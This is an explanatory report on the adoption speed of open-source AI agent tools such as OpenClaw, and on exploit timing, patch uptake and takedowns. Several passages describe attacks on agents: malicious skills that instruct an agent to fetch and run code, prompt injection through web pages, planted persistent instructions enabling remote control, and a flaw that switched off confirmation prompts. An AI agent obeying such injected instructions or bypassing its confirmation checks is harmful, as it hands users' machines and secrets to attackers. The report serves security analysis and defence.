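# How fast open-source AI agent tools spread, and how long safety responses take

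## Agent tools and the sequence of events from release to repair

An AI agent tool is software that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, towards a goal that a person has set. If the tool is open source, anyone may read, copy, change and run its code. People can install such a tool in minutes without asking permission, so a popular one can reach many machines quickly. When somebody later finds a flaw, the repair has to reach the machines where the tool is already installed.

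The best-known tool of this kind is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that spread unusually fast after the programmer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025. It changed its name several times in its first months. The developer Simon Willison (2026) used the project's code history to date the last two changes, from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and from Moltbot to OpenClaw on 30 January. Security reports from that winter may use any of the three names. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. According to the OpenClaw website, the Foundation gives the software away under a permissive licence and offers no paid or hosted version.

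### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is self-hosted, meaning it runs on the user's laptop, home server or rented server. The user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its central part is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* explains that the Gateway connects the chat apps, the user's tools and an external language model.

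A user might write, "Move my dentist's appointment to next week and tell Anna I'm free on Thursday." The Gateway receives the message, and OpenClaw sends it to the language model along with whatever it has stored about earlier conversations and the user's preferences. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though users can also run one themselves. It sends back text, which may be a reply to the user or a request for an action, such as opening a calendar, reading a file or running a command. OpenClaw carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the task is done. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists this alternation of reasoning and action among several working patterns that the software supports.

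The model can act on the machine only through OpenClaw, which can read and write files, send email, fill in web forms and run shell commands, the typed instructions with which a user can make an operating system do almost anything. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the ordinary one-person setup runs commands without asking the user to approve them. The maintainers say this is intentional, for ease of use. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers recall that after they restricted the agent's workspace, users complained.

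The design assumes that each Gateway serves one trusted person or one team whose members trust each other. Anyone else who can get a message to the agent can use the powers its owner gave it.

### Skills, registries and forks

A skill is an add-on that tells the agent how to do something, such as filing an expense claim. Wang and colleagues describe a typical skill as having a description of what it is for and when to use it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. A malicious skill doesn't have to contain harmful code, as a conventional malicious add-on does, because its instructions can direct the agent to fetch and run that code. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit organisation that catalogues methods of attack, describes a demonstration from 26 January 2026 in which researchers hid such instructions in a skill and so ran code of their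 choosing on the user's system.

Users get skills from a registry, a public catalogue from which they can install software with a single command. Programmers have long used registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python to share packages, which are reusable pieces of code. OpenClaw is available through npm, and its skills have their own registry, ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone may upload a skill if they have an old enough account on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Automated checks scan each upload, and moderators can hide a skill or ban the account behind it. But installing a skill puts a copy in the user's workspace, and hiding the catalogue entry does not affect that copy.

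Copies of code can also outlast the original. A repository is the folder, with its full history, in which a project keeps its code, and a fork is an independent copy of a repository under someone else's control. If the owner of a public repository deletes it, its public forks survive, and an active one becomes the head of the remaining family of copies, according to GitHub's *Forks*. Forks may also survive a forced removal. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* states that the company will not automatically disable the forks of a repository that it disables. The guide concerns copyright, and GitHub may treat dangerous code more strictly, but it cannot delete the copies that people have downloaded to their own computers.

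### Two kinds of harm

In the first kind of harm, attackers target the people who use the tool. Some get in through exposed instances, which are running copies that anyone can reach from the public internet. MITRE reports that on 25 January 2026 a researcher found many OpenClaw control pages exposed in this way, read the passwords and keys stored behind them, and gained full control of the software's environment just by chatting with the agent. Other attackers use the registry, ClawHub. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that criminals had planted skills there. Two of these skills carried infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other secrets, for Apple computers.

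A third route is prompt injection, which requires neither unsecured access nor a harmful skill. Language models take in instructions and information as the same stream of text, so a model that reads a web page may follow an instruction hidden in it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent summarising a page that contains hidden instructions to disclose what it knows about its user.

The second kind of harm falls on outsiders. The person running the agent tool is the attacker, as with ARTEX, another open-source tool, and the software does what its user wants. Repairing the tool will not help, because the attacker has no reason to install the fix. Defenders can try to remove the tool from public sites or cut off the attacker's access to a language model, but mostly they have to repair the systems under attack, whose owners may never have heard of the tool.

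The two kinds can overlap. In a demonstration that MITRE dates to 3 February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a script, which planted lasting instructions in the agent's prompts. An attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. The machine's owner is a victim, but the attacker could also use the machine to attack someone else.

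### The timeline

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and exploiting it means using it in an attack. The fix, or patch, normally comes as a new version of the software. Up to seven events occur between the release of a tool and the end of the danger.

| Event | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The tool, or a new version of it, becomes available | Its developers |
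| Spread | People install it, and some leave it exposed to the internet | Users |
| Discovery or first abuse | Someone finds a flaw, or first uses the tool or a skill to do harm | A researcher or an attacker |
| Disclosure | The flaw becomes public knowledge | Usually the researcher or the developers |
| Fix published | A version without the flaw becomes available | The developers |
| Fix installed | The repaired version replaces the old one on each machine | Every user separately |
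| Abusive copies removed | Malicious skills, packages, repositories or websites go offline | Whoever hosts them |

A fix can come out before a flaw is made public. On 1 February 2026, the security company Depthfirst disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker take over a user's computer if the user clicked one link. The attacker's web page could reach the Gateway through the user's browser, turn off the Gateway's confirmation prompts, and then run commands on the computer. According to SecurityWeek, OpenClaw had already released a fix on 29 January. The maintainers ask researchers to report flaws by private email and to publish nothing until a fix is out.

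Private reporting cannot keep a flaw fully secret once an open-source project publishes the fix, because a capable attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. This is true even if the official disclosure comes later. The situation is worse when attackers find and use the flaw before the developers know it exists.

Some dangers, such as prompt injection, have no repair date because no software update removes them. OpenClaw's maintainers count prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also breaks through one of the software's own barriers, such as a login or a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits the damage a program can do). Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry when he announced the new name on the OpenClaw blog. Response times are most meaningful for flaws in the code and malicious uploads, because people can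 identify when those problems began and ended.

Three labels help people to keep track of flaws:

- A CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public identifier of a single flaw; the one-click flaw in OpenClaw is CVE-2026-25253.
- A severity score, most often on a scale from 0 to 10, rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow.
- The KEV catalogue, for Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, is a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of flaws that it has evidence of attackers using.

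Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports rated "critical", they had published 14 and rejected 95. The maintainers were judging their own software, under a trust model that doesn't treat running commands without approval as a flaw, and a stricter judge would have accepted more reports. But if Steinberger's examples are typical, most of the rejected critical reports would be valid only under a very different standard. One of them listed as a flaw that plugins execute code, which is their purpose. A large number of alarming reports is therefore weak evidence of danger. An entry in the KEV catalogue is much stronger evidence, because it is based on an actual attack. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is less informative,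 because attacks can go unnoticed.

### Why a published fix does not make users safe

When a company runs a web service, it repairs the code on its own servers, and everyone who uses the service from then on gets the repaired version. The company can change safety settings the same way. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said that from the following week, new sessions in most of its Claude apps would start in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic made that choice for users on several subscription plans, but it promised to email the administrators of business customers first, so even a central operator does not always move everyone on the same day.

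Nobody can do this for OpenClaw. By default, an installation sends the Foundation only a daily check for new versions, which the user can switch off. The Foundation can publish a repaired version and announce it. The company behind the language model can change the model, but that does not repair the flawed program on the user's machine.

The remaining steps are up to the user. OpenClaw's *Updating* lists them: run the update command, run a diagnostic program, restart the Gateway and check that it works. The recommended command usually restarts the Gateway itself. People who update another way have to remember to restart it. Until they do, the running program may keep using the old code and leave them vulnerable, even though they have downloaded the fix.

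OpenClaw has an automatic updater, but according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* it is off by default. It also works only if the Gateway runs as a managed service, which the operating system can stop and restart unattended. A Gateway started by hand in a terminal shows a notice about the new version but keeps running the old one. One release channel, meant for people who want fewer changes, never installs updates automatically.

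Users may also have good reasons to delay an update. In OpenClaw's *Release notes*, the maintainers told people running several agents on one Gateway to review their settings before upgrading, because the new defaults let agents read each other's conversations, including those of other users. A careful administrator would finish that review first, and would meanwhile stay exposed to any other problems the release fixed. Updates can also fail. According to its release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* gives users a clearer way to restore a working installation after a failed update, which suggests that failures had been a problem.

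Users can set npm to reject any version younger than a certain age, which gives others time to notice if criminals have tampered with a new release. The setting also delays urgent fixes. OpenClaw's update command overrides it, on the reasoning that a person who asks for an update wants it now. Users can therefore install a repair sooner, but they could also install a release that had been tampered with before anyone noticed.

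### The four speeds

Four measurements describe how quickly events move from release to repair. The first is adoption, the growth in the number of installed copies. Its natural unit is the doubling time, which is how long that number takes to double. Adoption determines how many machines a flaw can affect by the time anyone finds it.

The speed of exploitation is measured by the time to exploit, which is the number of days from the release of a patch, or from disclosure, to the first known attack. The figure is negative if the attack came first. The two starting points can be days apart, as they were for the one-click flaw, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they count from the same event. The first attack detected may also come well after the first one that took place, so measured times will tend to overstate how much time defenders had.

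Patch uptake is the share of affected machines that have the fix over time. Its half-life is the time it takes to repair half of the machines still vulnerable. The speed of uptake depends on thousands of separate decisions by users, and it is hard to measure because outside observers can't count machines that sit behind home routers and send no version checks.

A takedown is the removal of an abusive package, skill, repository or website by its host. Takedown time can be measured from the upload, to show how long the public was at risk, or from the first complaint, to show how quickly the host reacted. A registry that acts within an hour of every complaint may still offer a malicious skill for weeks if nobody complains. Unlike a patch, which closes the hole on any machine where it is installed, a takedown only prevents further downloads. People who already have the skill must learn of the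 problem and delete it themselves.

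## How fast agent tools spread

OpenClaw has no central list of users, so estimates of how fast it spread rely on indirect measures. Two of these, GitHub stars and internet scans, have enough dated figures to draw a curve. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so stars measure attention. Security companies scan the internet for exposed instances, so their counts cover only some of the copies actually running.

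### OpenClaw's growth curve

Willison (2026) dates the project's first commit, or saved change to the code, to 25 November 2025, though the project history he extracted in May begins a day earlier. The wider public noticed two months later. On 26 January 2026 the project's GitHub page, still under the name Clawdbot, showed 31,795 stars. The total had passed 114,000 by 30 January (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*) and was 196,000 by 15 February. Star History, a website that charts GitHub stars, showed 372,800 on 19 May (*openclaw/openclaw*, 2026), and GitHub showed about 388,000 on 26 August.

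A quantity that grows exponentially doubles again and again in the same length of time. If it starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T days, then after t days it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

To find T from two counts, N₀ and N₁, taken t days apart, one turns the formula round:

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₁ ÷ N₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 26 to 30 January this gives 4 × 0.693 ÷ 1.277, or 2.2 days. The same calculation for later periods shows how soon the pace slackened.

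| Period in 2026 | Stars at start and end | New stars a day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 30 January | 31,795 to 114,000 | 20,600 | 2.2 days |
| 30 January to 15 February | 114,000 to 196,000 | 5,100 | 20 days |
| 15 February to 19 May | 196,000 to 372,800 | 1,900 | 100 days |
| 19 May to 26 August | 372,800 to 388,000 | 150 | 4.7 years |

The doubling time was about 195 days over the full period from 15 February to 26 August, but growth was uneven. The total grew solidly in spring, then barely changed over the summer.

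Exponential growth has to end when a tool runs out of people who might want it, which is why adoption curves tend to look like a stretched letter S. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the day on which the count reaches half of K and grows fastest. The logistic curve fits OpenClaw's star counts badly. A curve with a ceiling of 390,000 that passes through the counts of 26 and 30 January would reach about 388,000 by 15 February, almost twice the true figure. A logistic curve slows down as gradually as it speeds up, whereas OpenClaw's count rose steeply within days and then took months to level off.

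The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed in 1969 for sales of new consumer goods, is more flexible. It makes the number of new users at any moment

dN/dt = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

where p stands for people who adopt because of news or advertising and q for people who adopt because others already have. Growth peaks when N/K equals (1 − p/q) ÷ 2, so a large p brings the peak forward. OpenClaw's stars grew fastest somewhere between 8% and 29% of a 390,000 ceiling, which would require p to be between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 times q. But a p that large would also mean fast growth from the first day, and OpenClaw needed two months to collect its first 32,000 stars. The model works only if its clock starts in late January, when the project became news. Neither formula would have told a forecaster in January where the ceiling lay, because very different values of K fit the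 first few points of a curve almost equally well.

Exposed instances rose about as fast as stars in the last week of January. MITRE's account of 25 January describes only hundreds of exposed control pages. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, reports growth from around 1,000 instances to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. Even if that growth took a full seven days, the doubling time was under 1.6 days.

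The starting figure is the least reliable number in this estimate. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, compares slow and fast scans of the same software. Cruz explains that a scan of hundreds of ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen for connections) takes a long time to cover the internet, so a low early count partly reflects machines the scanner hasn't reached yet. If Censys had at first missed two copies out of three, the real doubling time would have been about 2.5 days. Cruz then built a scan of OpenClaw's usual port alone, which finished within hours, and found 177% more copies on 28 January than on 27 January. At that pace the number would double every 16 hours, though this was the largest daily jump Cruz recorded.

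The gap between 1.6 days for exposed instances and 195 days for stars is mostly due to the difference between January and the months that followed, so it isn't evidence that running copies multiply a hundred times faster than stars.

### What each number counts

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project without installing it, and people can install OpenClaw without an account. A star also stays in the total after the person who gave it stops using the tool. Some stars are fraudulent, since sellers offer them in bulk from fake accounts or people paid to click, and readers can't tell how many from the total alone. Buying 10,000 stars would supply half the total of a project with 20,000 but under 3% of OpenClaw's, so bought stars are a greater problem for comparisons between small projects. GitHub reports a related trick at OpenClaw, where people copied other contributors' proposed changes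 to collect badges that the maintainers treated as a sign of trust.

OpenClaw's forks rose from 3,644 on 26 January to about 81,000 on 26 August. Developers usually fork a repository to change its code or to propose a change to the original, so forks mainly measure interest among programmers. Installing OpenClaw from npm doesn't create a fork, and many forks are never run.

Downloads are a closer measure of use than stars, but they greatly overstate the number of users. The security company Snyk listed 1,598,993 npm downloads of OpenClaw in a week, when the project had 353,800 stars. Each new version a user installs adds to that figure, and so does each fresh copy that an automated system builds for a test. Amplifying's *npm downloads* reports that daily installs of another agent tool, OpenAI's Codex, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for one week in May 2026 and then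 fell straight back. However, npm doesn't count copies that people install another way.

An internet scan detects running software, so it is the most useful of these measures for security questions. It can miss copies on home networks and copies behind services such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which give the owner remote access without exposing the machine to the whole internet. Censys found no authoritative figures for how many people use OpenClaw behind such services.

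The copies that scans find are visible because of how people set the software up. In the typical sequence Cruz describes, a user rents a cheap server and picks the installer option that makes OpenClaw listen on every network connection. The browser then blocks access because the connection isn't secure. To get past this, the user either puts another web server in front of OpenClaw, which can make every visitor look like a local user, or turns off the check. Censys states that OpenClaw listens only on the user's own machine by default, but Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* relays the opposite claim from the security company SecurityScorecard. Either way, scans mostly find copies on rented servers, and the people who run those may differ a good deal from people who run OpenClaw at home.

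OpenClaw's daily version checks could provide a better count, because they also come from copies that no scanner can reach.

### Why the totals for exposed instances conflict

Three widely circulated counts of OpenClaw agents online differ by a factor of eight. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported SecurityScorecard's total of more than 135,000. In late March, at the RSA security conference, Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys's database during an interview with VentureBeat and read out a figure of almost half a million. A week later, CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, searched the same database and found 63,070.

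| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What the count included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct copies seen on the usual port in any daily scan | Over 30,000 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Copies identified by the icon of their control page | 40,214 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Not stated | Over 135,000 |
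| 24 March | Maor, in VentureBeat | Not stated | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Services labelled as OpenClaw on four ports, scanned since 30 March | 63,070 |

The choice of what to count can change a total by more than 10,000. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard's first study found 24,034 instances by page title and 40,214 by icon. Of those found by icon, 23,505 had an active control panel. The study also counted 28,663 unique internet addresses, a lower figure because several instances can share one address. Techzine presents the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 as growth during the investigation, but part of it may come from SecurityScorecard's switch from titles to icons, which was a better method. Titles were especially unreliable that winter because the project's name had changed, and Censys's search on 31 January looked for the two older names a day after the project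 became OpenClaw.

Counts also depend on the period they cover. Cruz's figure includes every copy that appeared on any of 13 days, even those that people tried for an afternoon and deleted, so it must be higher than the number online on an average day. SecurityScorecard's 135,000 may also be cumulative, since Constantinescu describes it as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day, and adoption can't triple in hours. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes and whose total kept rising after the first 24 hours of scanning had found over 40,000. If the dashboard keeps machines that have since gone offline, its total can only go up, but the company's description doesn't make clear whether it does.

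The gap between Maor's count and CyberDesserts's is harder to explain by timing. Both used Censys's database, one week apart. If they had counted the same thing, seven out of every eight exposed copies would have disappeared in that week. CyberDesserts's published query counts only services that Censys had labelled as OpenClaw and had seen within the previous two days. VentureBeat doesn't give Maor's query. The most likely explanation is that it was broader and picked up old records, pages that only mention OpenClaw, or several results for the same machine, but nobody can confirm this without the query. Maor's count of 230,000 from the week before has the same problem, so the doubling Maor described in the interview can't be used as a growth rate.

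CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, but this is doubtful. The figure compares a count from SecurityScorecard with one from Censys, and one of the two may be cumulative. CyberDesserts argues that the companies use similar methods, since both recognise the software by how it responds. However, Censys's own counts rose from 21,639 on 31 January to 63,070 on 31 March, a doubling time of 38 days. The Censys searches also differed, because the first used page titles and the second used product labels, but their results are more comparable than counts from two companies. Other evidence also points to new users in March. CyberDesserts cites press reports of mass installation events outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the Chinese company Tencent, and about half of the 63,070 copies ran on the servers of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

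Of the three large totals, 63,070 is the most trustworthy because it has a date and a query that others can examine. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, nevertheless uses the largest, reporting "approximately 500,000+" internet-facing instances in late March. It adds that over 30,000 exposed instances had serious security risks "during the same reporting window". But VentureBeat attributes the second number to Bitsight, whose scans ended on 8 February.

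These totals don't measure how many machines an attacker could take over. Censys found that most of the control pages it located still required an access token. The protection varied with the token, though, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one.

### The growth of ClawHub

OpenClaw's skill registry grew later than the tool's fame did. Willison reported that it held "thousands" of skills on 30 January. For *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) downloaded the catalogue repeatedly and reconstructed a total of 33,399 listings in March. By 22 June there were 65,175, an increase of 95% in 91 days and a doubling time of about 94 days. Net growth then slowed from about 350 listings a day to about 130, and the total reached 68,096 three weeks later.

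Uploads peaked in March. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March and 14,994 from April. Skills that disappeared before June are missing from both figures, so the true number of uploads was higher. The March reconstruction contained over 2,300 listings that were gone three months later.

Use was far less evenly spread than supply. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 47% of all downloads, while half of the skills had 515 downloads or fewer. These download counts have the same weaknesses as npm's, and a few hundred downloads could come from far fewer people. Even so, the typical skill got some attention, and with hundreds of new ones arriving daily, people could not have read them all closely. Most of the checking was left to ClawHub's automated scanners, because users gave little feedback and 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

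Work on OpenClaw itself peaked later still. According to Xiong and Zhang, problem reports and proposed changes peaked in March, but monthly commits rose from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May before falling to 7,124 in June. That peak in commits came about four months after the rush of new stars. Any change can introduce a flaw, so new flaws may still appear after the star count levels off.

### Is OpenClaw typical?

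GitHub describes OpenClaw as the fastest-growing project in its history. People said much the same about AutoGPT three years earlier. AutoGPT was an early attempt to make OpenAI's GPT-4 model pursue a goal without supervision. Its creator released it on 30 March 2023, according to *What is AutoGPT?* (Belcic). Changelog Nightly (2023), a newsletter that lists trending GitHub projects, recorded 2,104 stars three days later. *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (Vibe Agent Making, 2026) reports that AutoGPT reached 30,000 stars on 12 April and 100,000 a few weeks after that. From 2 to 12 April, its star count doubled every 2.6 days on average, close to OpenClaw's rate in late January.

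AutoGPT's rapid growth has since slowed. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) lists 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, and Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) counts only 826 new stars in the 61 days to 27 November. The total still includes stars people gave the program in 2023, though according to Vibe Agent Making that program no longer exists because the project has since turned into something else.

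Hermes Agent, which the company Nous Research released in early 2026, took a slower route. It had 3,906 stars on 10 March, according to Changelog Nightly (2026). Later issues of the newsletter give 45,481 for 9 April, 90,155 for 15 April and 116,863 for 25 April. The doubling time was about 8 days from 10 March to 15 April, and 27 days over the ten days after that. (The newsletter also prints a daily increase, but the one in its 13 April issue, 1,654, is only a fifth of the daily growth that its own totals imply for that week, so the totals are the safer basis.)

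Hermes Agent then kept growing for longer than OpenClaw did. beam's *hermes-agent added 13,815 stars in 7 days* (2026) put it at 167,532 stars in late May, and Star History's *NousResearch/hermes-agent* (2026) put it at 258,400 on 29 October. It gained about 600 stars a day over those five months, while OpenClaw gained 150 a day over the summer. Hermes Agent returned to GitHub's list of trending projects every month from March to September, so its growth looks more like a series of waves than a single S-curve.

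At least one project has spread faster than OpenClaw. On 31 March 2026 the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became public, and the programmer Sigrid Jin rewrote its main features overnight and released the result as claw-code. The newsletter Natural20 reports that claw-code gained 50,000 stars within two hours and 100,000 in under a day. Claw Times found different totals in the project's own publicity, but Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) shows it had 191,900 stars by 19 May.

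It also had 109,900 forks, or 57 for every 100 stars, compared with 20 to 25 for OpenClaw, AutoGPT and Hermes Agent. People may have rushed to copy the code because they expected Anthropic to get it taken down, or automated accounts may have inflated the numbers. The ratio isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and neither would mean that many people were running the software.

| Tool | Rise used for the calculation | Doubling time | Latest total |
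|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 2,104 to 30,000 stars, 2 to 12 April 2023 | 2.6 days | 187,900 (1 November 2026) |
| OpenClaw | 31,795 to 114,000, 26 to 30 January 2026 | 2.2 days | 388,000 (26 August 2026) |
| nanobot | 2,290 to 11,206, 2 to 6 February 2026 | 1.7 days | 20,447 (16 February 2026) |
| Hermes Agent | 3,906 to 90,155, 10 March to 15 April 2026 | 8 days | 258,400 (29 October 2026) |
| claw-code | 50,000 to 100,000, within a day of release | Under a day | 191,900 (19 May 2026) |

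A lightweight imitation of OpenClaw called nanobot had 471 stars on 1 February, the day its code became public, and 2,290 the next day. By 6 February it had 11,206, which makes its early growth slightly faster than OpenClaw's. Growth then slowed. It had 20,447 stars on 16 February, and its doubling time had lengthened to more than 11 days. Nobody could have told from each tool's first week which one would end up with hundreds of thousands of stars.

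OpenClaw's early speed is therefore fairly ordinary, at least among tools that take off at all, but its size is extreme. Other alternatives to it have stayed much smaller. nanoclaw had 31,100 stars on 1 November (Star History, *nanocoai/nanoclaw*, 2026). Later that month, zeroclaw had 33,600 (24 November; Star History, *zeroclaw-labs/zeroclaw*, 2026) and ironclaw had 12,700 (Star History, *nearai/ironclaw*, 2026). OpenClaw has 11 to 31 times as many stars as these tools. Even they are successes, since websites that track trending projects leave out the many that attract nobody.

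Estimating the number of machines at risk from these totals requires a ratio of exposed instances to stars, which is available only for OpenClaw. At the end of January, it had roughly one exposed instance for every five stars. There is little reason to expect the same ratio for nanoclaw, whose developers advertise that it runs in containers for security, or for claw-code, a coding tool that users have less need to reach from a phone.

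## How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The danger to running copies of a tool depends on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw. The best-known measure is Google's mean time to exploit, which counts the days from a patch's release to the first attack. Google's threat intelligence group put it at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's break-in investigators, Mandiant, estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that on average the first attack came a week before the patch was released. If that were typical, updating quickly would do little good.

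### How an average falls below zero

A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. In this invented example, developers fix 1,250 flaws in a year and attackers exploit ten of them, labelled A to J.

| Flaw | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from patch to first attack | −120 | −60 | −15 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 60 |

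The ten figures add up to −70, so the mean is −7 days, the same as Google's estimate. But the median is 3.5 days, and seven of the ten first attacks came after the patch. Leaving out flaw A alone would raise the mean to almost +6 days. Nobody attacked the other 1,240 flaws, so they have no time to exploit and are left out of the calculation. A user who installed every patch on the day it came out would have been too late for three of the 1,250 flaws.

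Kutscher gives neither the median nor the number of flaws behind Google's estimate, so the mean could reflect a few long-running secret attacks or a general shift towards earlier attacks. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix existed. The flaws affected SAP, Oracle and Microsoft products that organisations run on internet-facing servers.

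The patch for the Microsoft SharePoint flaw was worth installing even though attacks had already begun. At least two groups exploited the flaw before the fix came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Time to exploit measures only how soon the first attack comes, and the first attacker may be a spy with a handful of targets. Most owners of vulnerable machines are at greater risk from later, less selective attackers.

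### From publication to the KEV catalogue

In *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), the security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the KEV catalogue. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5 days. The mean is much higher than the median because some flaws enter the catalogue months after publication.

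A KEV listing comes later than the first attack, since somebody has to notice the attack and CISA has to see the evidence. Rapid7's intervals therefore overstate how long attackers took. The intervals could also have shortened because CISA worked faster, with no change in what attackers did. And if Rapid7 grouped flaws by year of publication, its count ended too soon to include flaws from late 2025 that were slow to be listed. Their absence would lower the mean for the latest year more than the median.

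Rapid7 confirmed attacks on only a small share of serious flaws, which makes the averages less alarming. In 2025, it confirmed exploitation of 146 of the roughly 18,100 newly disclosed flaws rated high or critical (a severity score of 7 or more), or 0.8%. The year before, it confirmed 71 out of about 16,200. The number of confirmed exploited flaws roughly doubled while disclosures rose by 12%, though better detection may account for part of the increase.

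The 0.8% is an average across flaws with very different risks. According to Rapid7, attackers prefer flaws they can exploit reliably, without a login and on many machines. A flaw in an exposed agent tool that met all three conditions would have a much higher chance of being attacked than one in 124. Rapid7 also counted flaws that had no known exploitation but that a standard prediction system scored at 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The count fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. A change in the scoring could explain the drop, but it is also consistent with attackers now leaving few promising flaws unexploited.

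### Two flaws in web software

React2Shell, a flaw in React, a library that many websites use, became public on 3 December 2025. CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's researchers, who have a worldwide network of honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks), saw groups with links to China trying to exploit the flaw within hours. In this case the attackers moved after disclosure, so an owner who updated the same day had a reasonable chance of being in time.

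It is harder to say when PHP2Shell, from October 2026, was discovered. The name covers two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on tens of millions of web servers. Under the right conditions, either could let a stranger run code on the server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team knew of no practical attack and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and a researcher at the security firm Calif independently reported that the same flaw allowed a serious attack. Another company, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August.

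The PHP project planned to release the fix on 22 October. According to the Foundation's account, which Willison quotes, the identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, without technical details. The project responded that evening by announcing the release and bringing it forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. At around 20:00 on the 20th, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped others write attack code sooner.

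Several honeypot operators published the times of their first sightings, including Amazon and the security companies OffSeq (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026) and GreyNoise (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* adds a later result from Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity.

| Event | Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Distance from the patch | Source |
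|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Amazon's honeypots | 17th | 4 days before | Moses |
| First suspicious request to OffSeq's honeypots | 20th, 21:57 | 16 hours before | OffSeq |
| First related activity on GreyNoise's sensors | 21st, 08:36 | 5 hours before | GreyNoise |
| Karimi's honeypots record 35 successful attacks | By the 26th | Up to 5 days after | SC Media UK |
| CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue | 26th | 5 days after | GreyNoise |
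| First successful attack on GreyNoise's sensors | 28th, 05:14 | Nearly 7 days after | GreyNoise |

PHP2Shell's time to exploit is −4 days if an attempt on a decoy counts as an attack, but several days above zero if only a successful attack counts. Rapid7 measures from publication to KEV listing, which gives +5 days, the same as the 2025 median. Studies that disagree about attackers' speed may therefore be describing the same events.

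The attempt on 17 October came three days before the identifiers leaked, so the leak can't explain it. Somebody may have heard about the flaw from a person involved in preparing the fix, or found it independently, as three research teams already had. OffSeq's first request arrived two hours after Calif's video, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

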